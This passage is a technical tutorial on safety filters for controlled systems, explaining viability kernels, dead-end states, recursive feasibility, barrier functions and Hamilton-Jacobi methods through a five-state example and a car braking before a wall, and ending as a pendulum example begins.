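# Recursive feasibility and dead-end states in safety filters

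## How an allowed action can lead to a state with no safe continuation

A safety filter checks each action an automated system is about to take, and passes, alters or replaces it to keep the system out of failure. The proposed actions may come from a hand-written controller or a learned policy (a rule, trained on data, that picks an action for each situation). *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on computer-assisted motor racing, describes the filter as a supervisory scheme that continuously monitors the system and adjusts its planned actions when they could end in catastrophe. Filters are appealing largely because they are practical. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that one filter can supervise a classical planner, a learned policy or a human operator without changes to any of them. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety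 Filter*, brought the main families of filter into a single framework.

A *state* is everything about the system and its surroundings that affects what can happen next. For a car on an empty road, position and speed are enough. An *action* is anything the controller can do in one time step, such as pressing the brake. The function f(x, a) gives the state that follows when the system takes action a in state x. *Constraints* are conditions that the state must meet, such as the car not touching a wall. A state that breaks a constraint is a *failure state*, and every other state is an *allowed state*.

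A state is allowed if it violates no constraint at that moment. A car heading for a wall at 100 km/h from two metres away is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything yet, but it will crash whatever the driver does. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on control methods that use machine learning, give this as the reason why satisfying the constraints now does not guarantee satisfying them later. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safe Value Functions* that an instruction to avoid failure states at each step is therefore insufficient, because it may become impossible to follow. An allowed state from which failure can no longer be avoided is a *dead-end state*.

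### A five-state example

Take a system with four allowed states, S, P, Q and R, and one failure state.

| State | Where its actions lead | Further steps it can spend in allowed states |
|---|---|---|
| S | P or Q | no limit |
| Q | Q (stay) or S | no limit |
| P | R | one |
| R | failure | none |

The simplest filter applies an *immediate check*, which accepts an action a in state x if the next state f(x, a) is in K₀, the set of allowed states. Castellano, Pan and Mallada (2025), in *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees*, call an action that passes this check "one-step feasible". Suppose the controller proposes moving from S to P. The filter accepts because P is allowed. The only action at P leads to R, which is also allowed, so the filter accepts again. The only action at R leads to failure, so the filter rejects it but has no other action to substitute.

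Checking one step further ahead does not prevent the dead end in this example. Call this test *one-step recursive feasibility*: the next state must be allowed and must offer at least one action that leads to another allowed state. In notation, f(x, a) ∈ K₁, where K₁ = {x ∈ K₀ : f(x, a) ∈ K₀ for some a}. R fails this test, so the filter now rejects the move from P to R. This is one step earlier than the simple filter's rejection but still too late, because P offers no other action. Rejecting the move from S to P would have helped, but the stricter filter still accepts it, because P is allowed and leads to R, which is also allowed.

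Looking further still gives a sequence of ever stricter sets. The *k-step viable set* Kₖ contains the states from which some choice of actions keeps the system in allowed states for k more steps, and each set follows from the one before:

Kₖ₊₁ = {x ∈ Kₖ : f(x, a) ∈ Kₖ for some a}.

In the example, K₀ = {S, P, Q, R}. R is removed first because its only action leads to failure, so K₁ = {S, P, Q}. P is removed next because no action from P leads to a state in K₁, so K₂ = {S, Q}. The next round removes nothing because S can move to Q and Q can stay at Q, so K₃ = K₂. A filter that requires the next state to lie in K₂ blocks the move from S to P.

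Two steps are enough here only because the corridor from P to failure is so short. If R is replaced by ten states in a row, P belongs to K₁₀, and a filter that requires membership of K₁₀ accepts the fatal move. For any fixed depth, a long enough corridor will lead the filter to accept a fatal move. A similar problem occurs in less artificial settings. In *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, Cserna, Doyle and colleagues (2018) ran a standard planning algorithm in two simulated worlds, a grid full of moving traffic and a racetrack on which the vehicle has inertia. The algorithm collided less often when it had more time to search before each decision, but even with 1,000 search expansions it could not keep the agent safe. On the racetrack, its estimate of the remaining distance made it less safe by favouring states close to the goal, which tended to be the fast ones.

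The states that remain after every round form the *viability kernel*, K∞, the set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the system in allowed states for ever. The dead ends are K₀ \ K∞, the allowed states outside the kernel. Here the kernel is {S, Q} and the dead ends are P and R.

The same distinction can be applied to actions, which is closer to what a filter has to decide. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) defines a "critical set" of state-action pairs in which the state lies in the kernel and the action leads out of it. In the example, the set contains only the move from S to P. It excludes the moves from P to R and from R to failure because failure is already unavoidable at P. A filter that blocks exactly the critical actions prevents every preventable failure without restricting any other action.

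### Why the elimination stops

On a finite set of states, each round of the procedure deletes every state that has no action leading to a remaining state. A deleted state never comes back, because each round tests against a smaller set than the last. The procedure stops when a round deletes nothing, since the next round would apply the same test to the same set. Every earlier round deletes at least one state, so four allowed states need at most four rounds.

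The same bound follows from counting. A run of four safe steps visits five states, including the first. Only four states are allowed, so the run must visit one of them twice, and the system can repeat the loop between those visits forever. With N allowed states, if the system can take N safe steps from a state, it can continue safely indefinitely, so K_N is the viability kernel. Often far fewer steps suffice. A run that starts in a dead end can neither enter the kernel nor repeat a state, so the number of dead ends is also a sufficient depth. That number is two in the example, but it is not known until the elimination is done.

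This argument depends on finiteness. With infinitely many actions, a state can have, for every n, an action that leads through n allowed states and then to failure. The system can then last for any number of steps chosen in advance, so the state belongs to every Kₖ, but it is a dead end because every action eventually leads to failure. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the shrinking sets converge to the kernel beyond the finite case, provided that the allowed set is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the dynamics are continuous in a suitable sense. The action set in the example violates the second condition. Even when the theorem applies, the rounds may continue forever.

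The amount of computation the finite version takes depends on where the search starts. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) compares several methods, including one that works backwards from failure. This method keeps a list of bad states and removes them one at a time. For each state it removes, it marks every action that can lead there, and it adds a new state to the list when all of that state's actions are marked. In the five-state example, it starts with failure and marks R's only action, so it adds R to the list. Processing R then adds P. Processing P marks one action of S, but S has another that is unmarked, so the procedure ends. Each bad state enters the list exactly once, so the running time grows linearly with the size of the transition graph.

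This method runs in linear time, but Schmalz and Jain judge it unusable in practice because there can be an enormous number of bad states, most of them irrelevant to the state being checked. An older algorithm, TarjanSafe, searches forwards from that state instead. If it guesses well, it visits only the states that a safe policy would visit, but if it guesses badly, it can search the same states repeatedly. Schmalz and Jain construct a family of problems with d layers and 2d + 2 states on which it must trace 2^d paths, so 30 layers give 62 states and over a billion paths. Their own algorithm, iPI, starts from a given policy, tries to prove it safe and changes it as little as possible when it finds a bad state. It matches TarjanSafe's best case and has a polynomial worst case. The two algorithms performed about equally on the existing benchmarks, but iPI scaled exponentially better on a version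 of the game Flappy Bird that Schmalz and Jain chose because it suits TarjanSafe badly.

All of this presupposes that someone can list the states. Six quantities at a hundred levels each already make a trillion of them.

### When one step is enough for ever

A one-step test fails in the example because it compares the next state with the wrong set. Let C be a set of allowed states in which every state has an action that keeps the system inside the set:

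for every x ∈ C there is an action a with f(x, a) ∈ C.

Control theorists call such a set *control-invariant*. The set {S, Q} is control-invariant, and so is {Q}, since the system can stay in Q. The set {S, P, Q} is not, because P leads out of it.

If the filter accepts an action exactly when f(x, a) ∈ C, and the system starts in C, then at least one acceptable action exists by the definition of C. Any acceptable action keeps the system in C, so an acceptable action also exists at every later step. The filter needs to look only one step ahead because the construction of C already accounts for the steps after that.

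The union of control-invariant sets is control-invariant, so there is a largest one, which is the viability kernel. Wang and Zhang prove that the two are equal under the conditions given above. A filter built on a smaller control-invariant set is just as safe but more restrictive. For example, a filter built on {Q} would hold the system at Q and refuse a return to S, although that return is harmless. Designers often accept this restriction because, as Castellano and colleagues note, it is hard to find any control-invariant set for a complicated system, let alone the largest.

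The argument above shows that this filter has *recursive feasibility*, meaning that if its problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. The term applies to filters and controllers, while "viable" applies to states. The immediate check lacks recursive feasibility because it has an acceptable action at S and at P but none at R. Ordinary model predictive control, which plans a limited number of steps ahead, takes the first and then replans, also lacks it. The usual remedy, which predictive safety filters also adopt, is to make every plan end in a control-invariant set. Some systems don't guarantee that a new plan will exist at each replanning step. One is *SANDO* (2026), a trajectory planner for unknown surroundings with moving obstacles, though in simulations and on hardware it often found a new plan before the old one ran out.

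The literature uses these terms less strictly. *Safely Probabilistically Complete Real-Time Planning and Exploration in Unknown Environments* (2018) calls states "viable" and its planning algorithm "recursively feasible", but *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control* (2025) applies "recursively feasible" to states. The phrase "one-step recursive feasibility" can cause worse confusion. In *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control* (2026), it refers to a theorem that a solution now implies a solution at the next step. Applying that theorem repeatedly gives safety forever, whereas membership of K₁, the meaning given to the phrase above, guarantees only one more allowed step.

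### Three things called a dead end

In planning research, a dead end is usually a state from which the goal cannot be reached. Cserna and colleagues use the word in this sense. Their example, a robot moving too fast towards an obstacle to avoid a crash, is also a dead end in the safety sense, but a state can be a dead end for planning and still be safe. A robot behind a locked door, for instance, may never reach its goal and never come to harm. In the traffic world of Cserna and colleagues, some cells are bunkers, where the agent can wait indefinitely while moving obstacles may permanently block its way to the goal. Such a state lies inside the viability kernel, so a filter that only prevents failure need not keep the system out of it.

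A dead end in the safety sense can also be a good state for a planner. If R is the goal in the five-state example, P is one step from success. If the system continues after reaching R, it fails one step later, so P is still a dead end in the safety sense. If the task ends at R, then R should have an action that leads back to itself, which is how Schmalz and Jain treat goals and other end states. Both R and P are then viable.

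A third usage of "dead end" is relative to a particular policy. Suppose a policy always moves from Q to S and from S to P. Starting at Q, it fails in four steps, even though Q is as safe as a state can be, so Q is a *policy-relative dead end*. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) use "safe dead end" in this sense in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*. They study robots whose policy turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements and stays fixed during use. An action can pass the local safety check but leave that policy with zero probability of completing the task safely, even if another controller might still complete it. Because they require the task to be completed, their notion also includes the planner's sense of a dead end.

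A state is viable if at least one policy stays safe from it, so the failure of one policy doesn't prove that the state is a true dead end. Proving that requires ruling out every policy, which backward elimination does. A different controller can keep the system safe when it starts in a policy-relative dead end, but no controller can when it starts in P.

### Disturbances and chance

So far an action has had one certain result. Real systems meet gusts of wind and slippery floors, and the models behind their filters contain errors. The *robust* version of the definitions adds a disturbance w, which can take any value in a known set W, and keeps a state only if some action works for every disturbance:

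Kₖ₊₁ = {x ∈ Kₖ : for some a, f(x, a, w) ∈ Kₖ for every w ∈ W}.

The order of "some" and "every" matters because the system must choose its action before the disturbance is known. Schmalz and Jain write the same rule as a minimum over actions of the maximum over outcomes, where failure has value 1 and safety has value 0.

Suppose that the move from S to Q can slip and land in P. The first two rounds go as before and leave {S, Q}. In the third, S drops out because each of its actions can now end in P, leaving only {Q}. In the original example, a system at the dead end P was certain to fail. In this robust version, S is also a dead end because no action there can guarantee safety, although the system may still reach Q and stay safe forever.

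Treating every possible slip as if an adversary controlled it can be very cautious. Wang and Zhang require that an action lead to a surviving state with probability 1, which excludes S even if the slip happens once in a million tries. A milder definition counts a state as safe if some policy keeps the system in allowed states with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. If the slip has probability 1%, the best policy at S moves to Q and stays there, which succeeds with probability 0.99. S is then safe for δ = 0.05 and unsafe for δ = 0.001. To compute these probabilities, the elimination procedure uses numbers instead of sets. It starts by giving every allowed state the value 1 and every failure state the value 0, then repeatedly replaces each allowed state's value with the highest expected value among its actions. After k rounds, a state's value is the highest attainable probability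 of staying in allowed states for k steps.

If some risk is unavoidable at every step, the probability of staying safe forever is zero, so a definition that requires safety forever would classify every state as unsafe. Probabilistic guarantees therefore often cover a fixed number of steps. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) uses "K-step δ-safety", and *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a viability kernel for a finite horizon. The meaning of δ also varies. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues call a policy δ-safe if it gives no single critical action a probability above δ, which limits the risk of one choice but not of a whole run.

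A tolerance also undermines the argument that one step is enough. Suppose a filter accepts any action after which the best continuation would keep the system safe with probability at least 0.95. With the 1% slip, it accepts the moves from Q to S and from S to Q. A controller that shuttles between the two passes the test every time but runs the 1% risk on every round trip. After a hundred trips, the probability that it has avoided P is about 37%, and this keeps falling towards zero because the filter applies the full allowance again at each step. One repair is to make the remaining allowance part of the state, as Nguyen and colleagues do with limits on cumulative safety cost, so that later steps cannot reuse what earlier steps have used.

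## A car braking before a wall: the dead ends computed exactly

Backward elimination worked on the five-state example because its states fit in a short table. A car's states can't all be listed, because its distance and speed can take infinitely many values. But for a car driving straight at a wall, a few lines of school physics give the exact viability kernel, so the car is a good test case for general methods of finding kernels.

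The state is the distance d to the wall, in metres, and the speed v, in metres per second. Once a second the controller picks an acceleration a between −5 and +5 m/s² and holds it until the next choice. After one step the new values are

d′ = d − v − a/2 and v′ = v + a.

The car cannot reverse, so if it comes to rest partway through a second, it stays at rest. A negative d means a crash. The allowed states are those with d ≥ 0, which include stopping with the bumper just touching the wall. Since the car never moves away from the wall, d is smallest within each step at the end, so checking it then catches any crash during the step.

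### The point of no return

Under full braking the car loses 5 m/s every second, so it stops after v/5 seconds and covers v²/10 metres on the way. No other sequence of actions stops it sooner. After t seconds its speed is at least v − 5t whatever the controller does, so it covers at least v²/10 metres before it comes to rest. If d is at least v²/10, full braking keeps the car safe for ever, and if d is smaller, nothing can. The viability kernel is therefore

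K∞ = {(d, v) : v² ≤ 10d},

and the dead ends are the allowed states with v² > 10d.

Suppose the car is 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s. It needs 40 m to stop, so it has 20 m to spare. The controller proposes full acceleration. One second later the car is 37.5 m from the wall at 25 m/s, which is an allowed state, so the immediate check accepts the action. One second of full braking from there leaves 15 m at 20 m/s, which is also allowed, so the stricter test of one-step recursive feasibility accepts the acceleration too. Another second of full braking would take 17.5 m, but only 15 m remain, so the car hits the wall at about 16 m/s, or 57 km/h. Even full braking could not prevent the crash after the acceleration, because the car needed 62.5 m to stop from 25 m/s and had only 37.5 m.

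A filter that requires the next state to lie in K∞ rejects the acceleration. From 60 m and 20 m/s, the next state is (40 − a/2, 20 + a), and the condition (20 + a)² ≤ 10(40 − a/2) simplifies to a² + 45a ≤ 0, which rules out every positive a. The 20 m to spare allow exactly one second of coasting, after which the car is 40 m from the wall, still at 20 m/s, and the filter permits only full braking.

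These results assume the brakes can deliver 5 m/s². If the road is wet and they manage only 4 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s is 50 m, not 40 m. The filter still allows the one second of coasting, and the car hits the wall at about 9 m/s. *Applied Safety Critical Control* (Gurriet, 2020), a thesis on bringing such guarantees to real robots, therefore separates the system from its model throughout and ties confidence in the system's safety to confidence in the model. In the robust version of the definitions, the designer would use the weakest plausible braking in the formula.

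### How far ahead the filter has to look

Full braking keeps the car further from the wall at every moment than any other choice, so a state belongs to the k-step viable set Kₖ exactly when the car does not reach the wall during k seconds of full braking. A car that is still moving after k seconds has covered kv − 2.5k² metres. The table gives the smallest distance to the wall, in metres, for states in each set.

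| Speed | K₀ | K₁ | K₂ | K₃ | K₄ | K₅ | K₆ | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 m/s | 0 | 17.5 | 30 | 37.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 25 m/s | 0 | 22.5 | 40 | 52.5 | 60 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 30 m/s | 0 | 27.5 | 50 | 67.5 | 80 | 87.5 | 90 | 90 |

Each row stops growing once k reaches the stopping time v/5. By then the car has stopped in front of the wall, where it can safely stay, so a plan that has lasted that long can continue forever. The parked car repeats its state every second, just as a long enough run had to repeat a state in the finite case.

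A shorter look-ahead fails, and the failure can be easy to miss because the filter still rejects full acceleration. From 60 m and 20 m/s, a filter that requires the next state to lie in K₂ accepts an acceleration of 3 m/s², which leaves the car 38.5 m from the wall at 23 m/s, when it needs 52.9 m to stop. With K₃ the largest acceptable acceleration falls to about 0.7 m/s², and with K₄ it reaches the correct value of zero.

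If the car has a top speed of 30 m/s, K₆ is the kernel. Without a top speed, every state still gets the right answer at some finite depth, but no one depth is enough for all states because a faster car needs a longer look-ahead. The argument also depends on a safe resting state. A car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and an aeroplane has no such state.

### Aubin's kernel and the tangency condition

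The general theory behind this calculation is viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his co-workers developed, usually in continuous time. At each state x, the controls allow a set F(x) of velocities, where "velocity" means the rate of change of the whole state. For the car, a velocity is the pair (−v, a), because the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at the chosen rate a. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1995), in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hölderian Case*, define the viability kernel of an allowed set K as before, but with continuous solutions instead of sequences of steps.

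That definition is awkward to check because it refers to the entire future. The central theorem replaces it with a condition on the present. At each point x of a closed set S, the *contingent cone* T(x) contains the directions that do not lead out of S. More exactly, z belongs to T(x) if a small step τz from x can end at a distance from S that is negligible compared with τ. Well inside S, every direction qualifies. On a smooth edge, only those that point inwards or run along the edge do. If F is regular enough (its sets of velocities must be convex, closed and bounded, among other things), S is viable exactly when F(x) contains a member of T(x) at every point x of S. An older result, Nagumo's theorem, covers a system whose control is already fixed. In Gurriet's version, the system stays in S exactly when its velocity lies in the cone at almost every moment.

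The condition exposes the car's dead ends without any simulation. Take the whole allowed set, d ≥ 0, and look at its edge, where d = 0. If v is positive, the distance is shrinking whatever the controller does, so every available velocity points out of the set, and the allowed set is not viable. Now take the kernel, whose edge is the parabola d = v²/10, and let h = d − v²/10 be the number of metres to spare. Its rate of change is

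ḣ = −v − va/5 = −v(1 + a/5).

On the edge, where h = 0, the rate ḣ must not be negative, and for a moving car only full braking, a = −5, satisfies this. Full braking keeps ḣ at zero, so the state follows the parabola until the car stops. With any weaker braking, the car enters a dead-end state.

Turriff and Broucke (2009), in *A Method to Construct Viability Kernels for Nonlinear Control Systems*, do such calculations by hand, partly because they think exact examples with fewer than five dimensions are good for teaching. In one of their systems, the control u lies between −1 and 1. Holding u = 1 reduces the speed towards the danger at a steady 1 unit per second, and the states this saves are bounded by the parabola x₁ = x₂²/2, almost the same answer as for the car. But at the edge point (1, −√2), the opposite setting, u = −1, slows the system more than three times as fast. A controller that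 can switch settings can use this to save states just outside the parabola, so these are dead ends only for controllers that hold one extreme setting. The stopping-distance argument worked for the car because braking hardest is the best choice at every moment. This takes one line to check for a car, but it may be the hard part of the calculation for other systems.

### Computing the kernel on a grid

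When no formula is available, the natural approach is to compute K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on until the sets stop shrinking. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), which applies viability theory to fisheries management, points out that these sets approximate the kernel from above, while control-invariant sets approximate it from below. Stopping the elimination early therefore leaves a set that still contains dead ends, which is a problem for a filter.

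If the sequence never stops, the states common to all the sets may not form the kernel. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre cite a result from Aubin's book *Viability Theory* that guarantees they do when K is closed and bounded and the set of possible next states is closed and varies with the current state in a suitably continuous way. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, state the result for any closed K. But the earlier counterexample, a state with infinitely many actions, can meet their conditions, so either K or the set of next states must also be bounded. The car's allowed set is unbounded, but its limited accelerations keep the set of next states bounded, so its sets converge to the kernel.

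A computer cannot store arbitrary sets, so Patrick Saint-Pierre's *Approximation of the viability kernel* (1994) runs the elimination on a grid. The algorithm replaces continuous motion with steps of fixed length and covers the allowed set with grid points. A step from one grid point rarely ends exactly on another, so requiring an exact match would delete nearly everything. The algorithm therefore lets each step end anywhere within a small radius of its computed end point, large enough to include at least one grid point. It then runs ordinary elimination, which must stop because the set of grid points is finite. According to a review of the paper, with a good choice of time step and grid, the computed kernels converge to the true one if the dynamics are Lipschitz, meaning that nearby states have similar velocities.

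Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre remark that two requirements on the radius conflict, since it must be large enough to cover what nearby states can do and small enough to stay close to the real dynamics. For Lipschitz dynamics, their convergence theorem limits the gap between a state and its nearest grid point to a constant times the square of the time step. Halving the time step may then require dividing the grid spacing by four, which multiplies the number of points by 16 in two dimensions and by 256 in four.

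At any finite spacing, the tolerance also makes the car appear to brake slightly better than it can. Take grid points 1 m and 1 m/s apart, which makes the radius half a unit. In four seconds of full braking from 20 m/s, the car covers 17.5, 12.5, 7.5 and 2.5 m, a total of 40 m. The algorithm may round these distances down to 17, 12, 7 and 2 m, for a total of 38 m, and so keep the grid points at 38 and 39 m, which are dead ends. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes this as approximating the kernel from the outside, with a share of false points that falls as the grid gets finer. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) is more pessimistic about existing grid methods for systems that move in steps, stating that the computed set may neither contain the true kernel nor lie inside it, and that it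 may label unsafe states as safe.

Liniger and Lygeros needed a reliable kernel because they used it to race miniature cars. Their earlier planner generated many short trajectories, discarded those that left the track and followed the one that made the most progress. That trajectory often led to a dead end, since a car that ends its plan at full speed just before a bend is still on the track but may be unable to get through the bend. They restricted the planner to the viability kernel and treated the rounding error as an opponent who shifts each state against the controller. A grid point stays in the kernel only if the controller can keep the car viable whatever the opponent does, and the result also holds for every state in the cell around the point. In simulations and on the real track, this more cautious kernel gave safer driving but slightly longer lap times. Using a kernel also reduced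 computation during the race, by a factor of ten in preliminary tests, because the planner no longer had to consider trajectories that led to dead ends, but it required much more computation beforehand.

### A number for every state

Kernel membership is a yes-or-no property, and a filter can use something finer. Let margin(x) be a number that is non-negative in allowed states and negative in failure states, such as the distance d. The *safety value* V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have from x onwards if it acts as well as possible. It satisfies

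V(x) = min(margin(x), max over a of V(f(x, a))).

The worst moment is either now or later, and the controller can influence only what happens later. A state lies in the kernel exactly when V(x) ≥ 0. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the kernel this way, with an added opponent who chooses the disturbances. Some papers measure danger instead of safety, which swaps max and min, as in *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper about humanoid robots.

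For the car, V = d − v²/10, which is how many metres short of the wall it would stop if it braked fully now. To give crashed states a value, we assume the car drives on through the wall. In the example, V starts at 20. Accelerating lowers it to 37.5 − 62.5 = −25, and it stays there through both seconds of braking because the car will now stop 25 m past the wall at best. V drops below zero at the fatal action, two steps before the crash.

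To compute V without a formula, one can start with V₀ = margin and apply the equation again and again. After k rounds, the states with a non-negative value are exactly those in Kₖ, so this is elimination with numbers in place of deletions. As the time step shrinks to zero, the equation turns into a partial differential equation of the Hamilton-Jacobi type:

min(margin(x) − V(x), max over a of V̇(x, a)) = 0,

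where V̇(x, a) is the rate at which V changes under action a. At each state, either the present margin is already the worst there will be, or the best action just manages to hold V constant. The car's V passes this test, since its rate of change is −v(1 + a/5), whose maximum, at a = −5, is zero. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is the family of methods that solve this equation, usually working backwards from the failure states. Schoellig and colleagues credit these methods with typically tight approximations of the largest safe set. The connection also runs the other way: Aubin and Frankowska (1995), in *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions*, express the value function of a general control problem as the viability kernel of an enlarged system and then compute it with the kernel algorithm.

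Both approaches normally need a grid, which limits them to small systems. A grid with m levels for each of n quantities has mⁿ points, so halving the spacing multiplies the work by 4 for the car in this section and by 64 for the six-dimensional model of how Liniger and Lygeros's race cars slide and turn. Liniger and Lygeros avoided the larger grid by planning with a simpler model that has position, heading and a fixed set of steady cornering speeds.

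Learning V from sampled experience needs no grid, but the equation is badly suited to it because it does not determine V. The constant function V = −100 also satisfies it at every state whose margin is at least −100. Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, use a correction by Jaime Fisac and colleagues, which mixes in a little of the present margin:

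V(x) = (1 − γ) margin(x) + γ min(margin(x), max over a of V(f(x, a))), with γ between 0 and 1.

This version has a single solution, and repeated updates converge to it. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true safety value. For a smaller γ, it can give an unsafe state a positive value. A car 39 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s will end up 1 m past it at best, so its true value is −1. With γ = 0.9, the corrected equation gives about +6, because the large distance at the start outweighs the crash four seconds later. With γ = 0.99, it gives about −0.25, which correctly classifies the state as a dead end.

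### Viability envelopes

In *Approximate Safety Enforcement Using Computed Viability Envelopes*, Kalisiak and van de Panne (2004) ran a filter based on these ideas on a desktop computer. It was meant to let people steer simulated vehicles freely and step in only when a crash would otherwise become unavoidable. They call the edge of the kernel the *viability envelope* and describe it as the set of all "points of no return". Their introductory example is a vertical version of the braking car, a rocket with limited thrust that has to land softly.

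Their simplest filter, *single-step containment*, applies the user's input if the next state lies inside the envelope and otherwise replaces it with the nearest input that keeps the state inside. This is the one-step test on a control-invariant set, so a safe input always exists.

The filter's designers disliked how abruptly it intervened. With the car 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the filter lets the driver coast, then slams on the brakes a second later. They therefore added a look-ahead, which projects the user's current input a few steps forward and intervenes as soon as the projected path leaves the envelope. The look-ahead is for comfort, since checking a single step is already safe when the envelope is exact. However, the method tries only constant inputs, and sometimes every constant input leads out of the envelope within the horizon even though a varying one would not. It then chooses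 the input that stays inside longest, which usually helps but is not guaranteed to.

Kalisiak and van de Panne had no formula for the envelope in most of their systems. They drew random states, used a slow but reliable procedure to decide which were viable, and kept only the samples near the envelope's edge. As it ran, the simulation gave each new state the label of its nearest sample. The rocket, with two state variables, needed 1,218 stored samples. A steerable car with three variables needed 42,117 on a track and 176,545 among four obstacles, and the whole system ran at about 30 steps a second. In trials with more dimensions, the number of samples appeared to grow exponentially, as it does with grids, even though only those near the edge were stored.

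Nearest-sample labels are sometimes wrong. If the filter mistakes a viable state for a dead end, it only restricts the driver more than necessary. If it mistakes a dead end for a viable state, it can let the vehicle enter a state where no safe input exists. In that case, the researchers used the input that leaves the envelope for the shortest time. They suggested shrinking the envelope slightly as a precaution, but had not tried it. How much such errors matter depends on the use. *Motion planning with viability filtering* (2007), Kalisiak's follow-up, uses learned viability models to prune a planner's search, often making it ten times faster. Mistaking a dead end for a viable state only slows the planner, because an ordinary collision check catches the error a few branches later.

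### Barrier functions on the same car

*Control barrier functions* avoid the grid altogether. The designer writes down a function h that is non-negative on a set of states meant to be safe, and the filter limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ(x, a) ≥ −α h(x), for some constant α > 0.

The closer h comes to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's proposal. Gurriet explains how this limit on h improves on the bare tangency condition, which restricts nothing until the state reaches the edge of the set, then suddenly restricts a great deal. The tangency condition is also undefined outside the set, where a real system with imperfect sensors will sometimes end up.

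For the car, take h = d − v²/10 again. The condition becomes

a ≤ −5 + 5αh/v.

Inside the kernel h is not negative, so the acceleration limit never falls below −5 m/s² and the filter always has at least one permitted action, full braking. With α = 1 and the car moving at 20 m/s, the filter allows coasting but no acceleration at 60 m, and requires at least 4 m/s² of braking at 44 m. The function h is also the car's safety value. Schoellig and colleagues note that a filter can use a value function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability in the same way as a barrier function.

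The guarantee assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously, but this car's controller acts only once a second. At 9.5 m and 5 m/s, the formula with α = 1 permits an acceleration of 2 m/s². After one second at that acceleration, the car is 3.5 m from the wall and moving at 7 m/s, but it needs 4.9 m to stop. A version for discrete steps avoids the problem by testing the next state directly: h(f(x, a)) ≥ (1 − α)h(x), with α between 0 and 1. With α = 1, this is the kernel test. Smaller values make the filter act earlier. For example, α = 0.25 requires about 3.6 m/s² of braking at 60 m and 20 m/s.

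Finding h was easy here because the kernel was already known. Without that knowledge, a designer might start from the constraint itself and use b = d. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration at all, so the barrier condition gives the filter nothing to choose between. The usual remedy is to go one derivative further. The designer picks a combination of b and its rate of change, say

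ψ = 0.5d − v,

and requires ψ̇ ≥ −ψ, which is the barrier condition with decay rate 1. As long as ψ stays non-negative, the speed never exceeds half the distance per second, and the car cannot hit the wall. Written out for the acceleration, the condition is

a ≤ 0.5d − 1.5v.

At 44 m and 20 m/s, ψ is 2, so the state is inside the set the barrier is supposed to protect. The condition requires an acceleration of −8 m/s² or lower, but the brakes can deliver only −5 m/s². The filter therefore has no solution, even though full braking would stop the car with 4 m to spare. So an empty list of permitted actions does not prove that a state is a dead end.

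The filter can also lose feasibility after starting from a feasible state. At 50 m and 20 m/s, the condition requires an acceleration of exactly −5 m/s², and the filter applies it. One second later the car is at 32.5 m and 15 m/s, where the condition requires −6.25 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver. Yet the car would stop 10 m before the wall if it kept braking at 5 m/s².

This filter rejects every action in some recoverable states, and at higher speeds it makes the opposite error of accepting an action in a dead end. A car 85 m from the wall at 30 m/s needs 90 m to stop, so it is certain to crash. Yet ψ is 12.5 in that state, and braking at only 2.5 m/s² satisfies the condition.

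Gurriet gives the general reason: safe inputs exist throughout a set only if the set is control-invariant, which depends partly on the input limits. On the edge ψ = 0, the car must brake at v/2 or more to stay inside the set, which it can do only at speeds up to 10 m/s. Below that speed, this barrier works as intended. To cover speeds up to 30 m/s, a designer can replace 0.5 with 1/6, so that full braking is always permitted. But the car must then keep at least 120 m from the wall at 20 m/s, three times its stopping distance.

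Another common approach is to soften the condition. Schoellig and colleagues describe formulations that allow violations but penalise them, so that the optimisation always has a solution. With a heavy enough penalty, the softened filter brakes at −5 m/s² when the car is travelling at 20 m/s, whether the wall is 44 m or 39 m away. The car stops in time from 44 m but crashes from 39 m. The filter reports a violation in both cases, and the size of the violation does not indicate which car will stop.

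## A pendulum under a predictive safety filter: a plan that always ends somewhere safe

The car that stops in time, unlike the one that crashes, has a complete plan, which is to brake until it comes to rest in front of the wall. A *predictive safety filter* looks for such a plan before it accepts an action. It needs a model of the system, a solver fast enough to run between actions, and a small set of states in which the designer already knows how to keep the system safe. It doesn't need a grid, a formula for the viability kernel or a barrier function.

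In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) designed such a filter for reinforcement learning, where an algorithm improves a policy by trial and error. With the filter in place, the learning algorithm can ignore the constraints. The researchers tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright with almost no room to overshoot.

### The problem the filter solves

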